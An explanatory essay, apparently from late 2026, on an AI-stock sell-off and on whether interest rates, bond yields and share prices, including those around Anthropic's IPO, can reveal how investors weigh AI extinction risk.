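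The votes against data centres are a more plausible cause of the fall on 5 November. Martin suggests that politics may finally have been the trigger. Frank Flight, a strategist at Citadel Securities, pointed out that developers can move to friendlier states but will lose time and money by doing so. Large technology companies that had already secured data centres held up fairly well, as one would expect if new centres had become harder to build.

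However, the results had been known for a day, and shares around the world had risen at first. Most of CoreWeave's fall also came before 5 November. It lost 10% that day, which took its total loss since May to 70%, so it had already lost about two-thirds of its value. Investors could also have been reacting to the Democrats' victory in general, because they expected tougher regulation of AI. A better test would compare developers that had projects in the towns that voted with similar developers that didn't.

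Huang's return is stronger evidence, because it came as a surprise and shares jumped the same day. It suggests that uncertainty about Nvidia's leadership had been holding prices down. Some investors were looking for bargains anyway after such a steep fall, so his return may not explain the whole 7% gain. His absence also can't explain why the Nasdaq-100 came close to a bear market two days after he got his job back.

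Doubts about whether AI will earn enough appear in nearly every account of the sell-off, but they had been around for months, so it's easy to attribute any bad day to them afterwards. The best evidence that they moved prices comes from 4 December, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue target. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese company that invested early in OpenAI, had been up 15% in Tokyo that day and finished down 7%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). That day's weak American jobs report can't have caused the reversal, because it came out after Tokyo had closed.

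Anthropic's rise on the same day suggests investors doubted OpenAI in particular, not AI companies in general. OpenAI had struggled to increase sales partly because its new model, GPT-6.2, got a lukewarm reception, according to RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026). Customers leaving OpenAI for Anthropic is bad news for Oracle but doesn't show that people are giving up on AI.

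Borrowing by investors probably made the falls steeper, whatever started them. In The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026), Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley says that many "fast money" investors had cut their borrowing and sold their technology shares, and might now have to buy back in. This selling and buying back would also help explain why prices swung so sharply in both directions.

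### A burst bubble

Those who think a bubble burst can point out that investors relied on sales that their own money had partly funded. The leading companies needed enormous growth to justify their spending, but OpenAI, on which several others depended, had apparently stopped growing for two months. CoreWeave's share price had fallen by far more than the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash, though their test applied to whole industries.

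The rebound in late November is weak evidence against them. The Nasdaq rose by about a third between late May and mid-July 2000, and people who took that as the end of the dot-com crash went on to lose most of their money. Prices may also have had much further to fall in December 2026. In October, Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard estimated that in a worst case, American shares could fall by at least 30% and loan losses could reach up to $200 billion. By 4 December the S&P 500 was less than 7% below its record.

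Fast-growing sales don't rule out a bubble either. Cisco, which made equipment for directing internet traffic, was profitable and increased its sales by more than half in the financial year that ended in July 2000. It was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Two years later, its sales were about the same, but its shares had lost more than 80% of their value.

### A correction in growing companies

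The other reading is that investors had become too excited about good companies and then partly corrected their mistake. OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly doubled between March and September, even on the lower figures. According to Bentzien (2026), in *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität*, the IMF acknowledges that the core AI companies have been profitable, which makes their share prices easier to justify. Even after a fall of 6.4% on 4 December, an index of chip companies was still up 32% for the year.

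Companies outside technology mostly escaped the sell-off. On 4 December more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, although the index lost 1.5%. In NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*, Joseph Brusuelas, an economist at the accounting firm RSM, said the AI bubble was deflating rather than bursting. A slow deflation would give companies time to cut their spending and repay loans.

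AI companies were also cheaper than the extreme cases of 2000, at least relative to their sales. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports that Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July. That is about $385 billion at an annual rate.

| Company | Date of valuation | Value | Yearly sales | Value divided by sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
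| eToys | 1999 | $7.7 billion | $30 million | 257 |
| Cisco | March 2000 | About $550 billion | $19 billion | 29 |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | $65 billion, from one unnamed source | 23 |
| Nvidia | October 2026 | About $6 trillion | $385 billion | 16 |

The comparison with Cisco is much less reassuring than the one with eToys. Anthropic's ratio was not far below Cisco's, and Cisco turned out to be a terrible investment at that price. Nvidia's ratio was about half of Cisco's, but its sales depend on customers who are spending borrowed money, some of it backed by Nvidia. If those customers cut their orders by half, Nvidia would look as expensive as Cisco did, even if its share price had not changed since October.

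### What would settle the question

Share prices alone can't show which reading is right, because both allow for a large fall. The amount of money coming from people and companies outside the AI industry would be better evidence. If hospitals, banks and ordinary subscribers keep spending more on AI, the data centres may pay for themselves even if OpenAI doesn't survive. But the boom will probably end when investors stop funding AI companies if most of the growth comes from those companies buying from their own investors.

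Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity, so large purchases under that agreement would be unusually direct evidence that demand had fallen short. Rents for older chips would also help to show the state of demand. If rents stay steady while share prices fall, the problem is more likely to be overpriced shares than useless data centres. Falling rents would be harder to interpret, since they could mean either weak demand or better new chips.

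Lenders' behaviour will also matter. A company with a growing customer base can usually renew its loans, even when share prices are falling. If sound data centre businesses fail because nobody will lend to them, the bust will have become the kind of credit problem that made earlier busts so harmful.

### Better AI and cheaper shares

Nothing in the accounts of the sell-off suggests that AI systems got worse or stopped improving as share prices fell. Google released three more Gemini 4 models (Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) within a month while Nvidia's shares were falling. New releases don't prove new abilities, though, and GPT-6.2 disappointed people.

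Progress in AI can be bad for some AI shares. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that the IMF saw "growing evidence" that AI capabilities may require less investment than people expected. If a laboratory learns to train an equally good model with half the chips, its costs fall and AGI may come closer, but its chip supplier could lose half an order. Cheaper AI might or might not attract enough new customers to make up for the lost sales.

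Investors also had reason to fear weak profits and powerful technology at the same time. On 4 December, as AI shares fell over concerns that OpenAI might not earn enough, Bitcoin dropped by nearly 12% at one point. NDTV Profit attributed Bitcoin's decline that month partly to concerns that AI and quantum computing could break the security that digital currencies depend on.

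## What market prices can and cannot say about catastrophe

The Nasdaq reached its record in October 2026, a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone. High AI share prices are weak evidence that investors had heard the doom narrative and rejected it, because someone who expects extinction has little reason to sell her shares.

### The missing trade

An investor who thinks a bank will fail can short its shares and profit when it does, but she can't collect on a bet that humans will go extinct. An insurance policy that paid $1 million on the day everyone died would be worthless, since nobody would be left to pay the claim or spend the money.

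Fear of extinction doesn't give her much reason to switch from shares to safer investments either. Suppose that in ten years, if people are still alive, a share will be worth $200 and a government bond will pay $100. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance of extinction before then, both are worth a fifth less to her, and the share is still worth twice as much as the bond. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and its bonds will "perform identically". He estimates that some of the company's riskier debt pays around 8.5% interest a year, well above what the American government pays. The extra interest can't be compensation for the risk of extinction, because extinction would wipe out government bonds too.

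Someone who doubts that she will be alive in 2045 can spend sooner, by saving less for retirement or borrowing money for a long holiday. But banks lend according to income and collateral, so she can't borrow much more than anyone else. She may also be wrong. If she puts the chance of doom at 20%, then by her own estimate she still has an 80% chance of having to repay the loan.

She could also bet that other investors will become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. But that bet depends on other investors' opinions, so she could lose it even if she is right about extinction.

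### Why hope and fear should both raise interest rates

If enough people spent sooner, saving would fall, borrowing would rise, and interest rates would go up. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) develops this idea. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. The paper argues that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) would be high, whether investors expected the result to be good or bad.

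The argument uses a standard formula:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- *ρ* is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting a year even if they are sure to be alive and no richer.
- *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction.
- *γ* is the strength of people's wish to even out their consumption over time.
- *g* is the yearly growth in consumption.

Each term represents a reason for a lender to value a dollar next year less than a dollar today. She has to wait for it, she may not be alive to spend it, and she will need it less if she is richer by then. When *γ* is 1, each 1% increase in her consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 1% less to her. She will lend only if the interest makes up for all three.

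The table shows some results for *ρ* = 1% and *γ* = 1. The last column gives the price of a bond that pays $100 in thirty years and nothing before then.

| What people expect | Growth (*g*) | Extinction risk (*δ*) | Interest rate (*r*) | Bond price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 0% | 3% | $41 |
| Ordinary growth, with a risk of extinction | 2% | 2% | 5% | $23 |
| Very fast growth | 10% | 0% | 11% | $4 |

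A 2% yearly risk of extinction adds up to a 45% chance within thirty years, but it raises the interest rate much less than very fast growth does.

In January 2023, Chow and his colleagues argued from low real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also treats interest rates as evidence against AGI arriving soon. It adds that people who expected to die soon might bid up the price of things they could enjoy immediately.

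Interest rates can at best show whether investors expect something dramatic. A high rate wouldn't show whether they feared extinction or expected faster growth. With the same *ρ* and *γ*, a rate of 5% could mean a 2% yearly risk of extinction, or no risk and growth of 4%.

### The same risk in share prices

Shares pay dividends far into the future, so a risk of extinction should lower their prices. In the formula that Pástor and Veronesi use, a share's price is next year's dividend divided by *r* − *g*. If dividends grow as fast as the economy and *γ* is 1, growth raises the dividends and the interest rate equally, and the two effects cancel out. That leaves

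price ÷ dividend ≈ 1 ÷ (*ρ* + *δ*)

With *ρ* = 1%, a share costs 100 times its dividend if there is no risk of extinction, and 33 times its dividend if the yearly risk is 2%. So in this model, shares would lose two-thirds of their value if investors came to fear a 2% yearly risk.

Whether a record share index means investors aren't afraid depends on the assumptions. If *γ* is 2 instead of 1, ordinary growth with no risk of extinction gives an interest rate of 5%, and the share again costs 33 times its dividend. Someone who saw only that ratio couldn't tell whether investors strongly wanted to even out their consumption or saw a nearly even chance of extinction within thirty years.

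Profits also don't have to grow with the economy. Suppose the technology that creates the 2% risk also triples a company's dividends. Its shares would then sell for 33 times a dividend that is three times as large, so their price would hardly change. An Nvidia shareholder might therefore be very afraid of AI and still think the share price is fair.

Investors hold different beliefs, and if short selling is difficult, the fears of people who own no AI shares may hardly affect the price.

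Interest rates have a similar problem, because even a frightening risk of extinction would be hard to detect in them. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, or a little over 1% a year. If every investor agreed with him, then under the formula, interest rates would rise by only about one percentage point. The American government's ten-year borrowing rate moved by nearly half a point in seven weeks in autumn 2026, and inflation, wars and central banks can easily move it by more.

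Fear of a catastrophe that people expect to survive could instead lower interest rates. Someone who fears that AI will wreck the economy, but not kill her, has a good reason to save for hard times. She will accept a lower rate on a safe bond because it will pay her when she most needs the money. If some investors fear extinction and others fear a depression, their effects on the interest rate could partly cancel out.

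### What happened to bonds when new models came out

Economists can avoid some of these problems by looking at how prices change when there is news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) did this with American government bonds. A change in an AI company's share price may only reflect its expected profits, but a government bond pays the same amount however well the company does. Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields, the yearly return from holding a bond until it is repaid, fell around the release of new models. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so a summary by MIT Sloan is wrong to report that prices fell.

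In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They followed yields from about six weeks before each release to six weeks after. Because many releases came close together, they used a regression to divide each day's change among the nearby releases. To see whether chance could explain the results, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

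On average, yields on some long-term bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point and stayed lower for weeks. The fall usually began before the release, possibly because some outsiders had already tried the model. When the researchers looked only at the three weeks on either side of the release and adjusted for the number of bonds tested, random dates produced a result this extreme about 4% of the time. With the full six weeks, the figure was 13%, so the evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming.

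Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to work out whether each release was good or bad news for AI progress. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases, and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases but not around the 13. Leaving out any one date made little difference, although leaving out certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 mostly behaved as they did around random dates.

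The direction of the change is strange. According to the formula, faster progress should raise yields, because investors would expect more growth or think an extreme outcome more likely, such as extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters. Falling yields would mean the opposite. In a simple model with *γ* = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. A mixture of the two is also possible.

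It is hard to believe that investors simply became less afraid of extinction. Over 30 releases, the falls in their estimate of its yearly chance would add up to 2.9 percentage points. Unless that estimate kept rising again between releases, it would have had to start at 2.9% or more in late 2022, when few investors were thinking about AI.

Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary bonds with inflation-protected ones due on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so if only investors' fear of extinction had changed, both prices should have moved by the same proportion. But ordinary long-term bonds gained more, which suggests that investors changed their minds about something else, possibly inflation.

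People have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. When an earlier version came out, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy, because bonds with no direct connection to AI respond to new models. Their evidence that markets respond to AI news is stronger than their evidence that investors hold any particular belief about the future.

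### Other reasons for yields to fall

Faster growth might lower interest rates if only some people gain from it. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero. The simple formula, with *ρ* = 1% and *γ* = 1, would give 12%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in this kind of model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. Office workers who own no shares may expect to lose their jobs, so they save more in safe investments, which pushes the yields on those investments down.

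Yet in an earlier model, Maresca (2025) found that beliefs about transformative AI could raise interest rates long before any breakthrough, because households competed for wealth. The same economist can therefore get opposite answers from different reasonable assumptions.

Ricardo Caballero, another economist, offers a more optimistic explanation. Rich people save a larger share of their income, so if AI makes them richer, they will have more money to lend, and interest rates may fall even if nobody expects to become poorer.

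Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations. They suggest that AI could make the American government a safer borrower, since faster growth would bring in more tax. But if investors thought default had become less likely, one would expect the cost of insuring against it to fall around the releases, and it mostly didn't change.

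The choice of AI models may matter too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which companies publish so that anyone can run them. Yields rose by about a tenth of a percentage point around the median open release, and with these releases included, the total effect of AI releases was hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may think that open models spread the benefits of AI differently, but the contrast with closed models could also be a coincidence in a small sample. Andrews and Farboodi still found similar results when they added models from Meta and DeepSeek, which both published open models, so the answer seems to depend on the list of models and the method.

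Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to Chow and his colleagues' argument on the grounds that economic growth "is not really one thing". Suppose AI makes people richer mainly by inventing things they can't buy today, such as a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to their lives. A person who expects this might save as much as she can, because a dollar will buy something far more valuable later. Saving like hers would push interest rates down, even though she is extremely hopeful about AI.

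### Whether investors would notice

Even if economists knew exactly how beliefs translate into prices, the beliefs could be wrong. Investors can be slow to recognise a danger. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, but the S&P 500 rose to a record on 19 February. It then lost about a third of its value in five weeks as the coronavirus spread. Investors had a strong incentive to pay attention, because anyone who sold before the fall could have bought the shares back for less.

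Traders have less incentive to price the risk of extinction correctly. Suppose a trader believes that the true yearly risk is 2% while everyone else ignores it. At the prices in the table above, she could sell a borrowed thirty-year bond for $41 and buy it back for $23 once others agreed with her. If they never agreed, she would make nothing and have to keep paying to borrow the bond. A trader who foresees a bank failure gets paid when it happens, even if she never convinces anybody.

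An investor who foresaw an economic boom would have a better chance of getting paid than one who foresaw extinction, since she would still be alive when interest rates rose. The low rates of 2023 were therefore better evidence that investors didn't expect very fast growth than that they had judged the risk of extinction correctly.

The people who know most about AI can't easily correct bond prices. Investors hold tens of trillions of dollars of American government debt, so a few thousand AI researchers could bet everything they own without moving its price for long.

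### Anthropic's warning to its shareholders

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 looks like a direct test of whether market prices reflect existential risk, since the company warned investors about that risk before they bought. Its prospectus, published on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

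The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is more cautious than many headlines. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) quotes the whole sentence. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers didn't use appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. It added that the danger would be greater if people misused such systems or gave them a lot of autonomy. Anthropic was describing advanced AI in general and didn't predict that its own models would kill anyone.

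The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), an article about a leaked draft, omits those conditions and reports that Anthropic's technology "poses" existential risks. By contrast, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company.

The warning is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic's leaders are. American companies have to disclose risks when they sell shares to the public, and a careful lawyer would probably include this one even if the directors thought it far-fetched. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Investors are used to seeing frightening possibilities in these documents and buying the shares anyway.

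Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. Direct Message News comments that investors can buy the upside, but "nobody can buy out of the downside."

Buying Anthropic's shares reveals little about how likely an investor thinks extinction is. Suppose she has $1,000 to save for ten years. If humanity survives, she expects the shares to turn it into $3,000 and a savings account to turn it into $1,500. If humanity doesn't survive, she gets nothing either way. She therefore prefers the shares whether she puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. Only a very large fear of extinction would change her behaviour, mainly by leading her to spend the $1,000 instead of saving it.

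The investor may not have planned to hold the shares for ten years. Someone who bought at $83 and sold on the first afternoon only had to believe that no catastrophe would happen before the market closed.

The purchase is better evidence about dangers that investors would live through. Buyers who paid $83 presumably didn't expect lawsuits, strict regulation or a serious accident to ruin the company soon. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" would mean for Anthropic's ability to grow. Anthropic warned that an accident involving a rival's AI could lead to a public backlash and new rules that hurt its business. An investor who foresees such an accident can sell her shares beforehand and keep the money, so investors have a reason to factor this danger into the share price.

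An investor who feared extinction might still have refused to invest on principle, because her money would help build the technology. But her $1,000 was about one part in 81 million of what Anthropic raised. She could reasonably think that by refusing she would miss a good investment and barely reduce the danger, even if all the investors together were increasing it.
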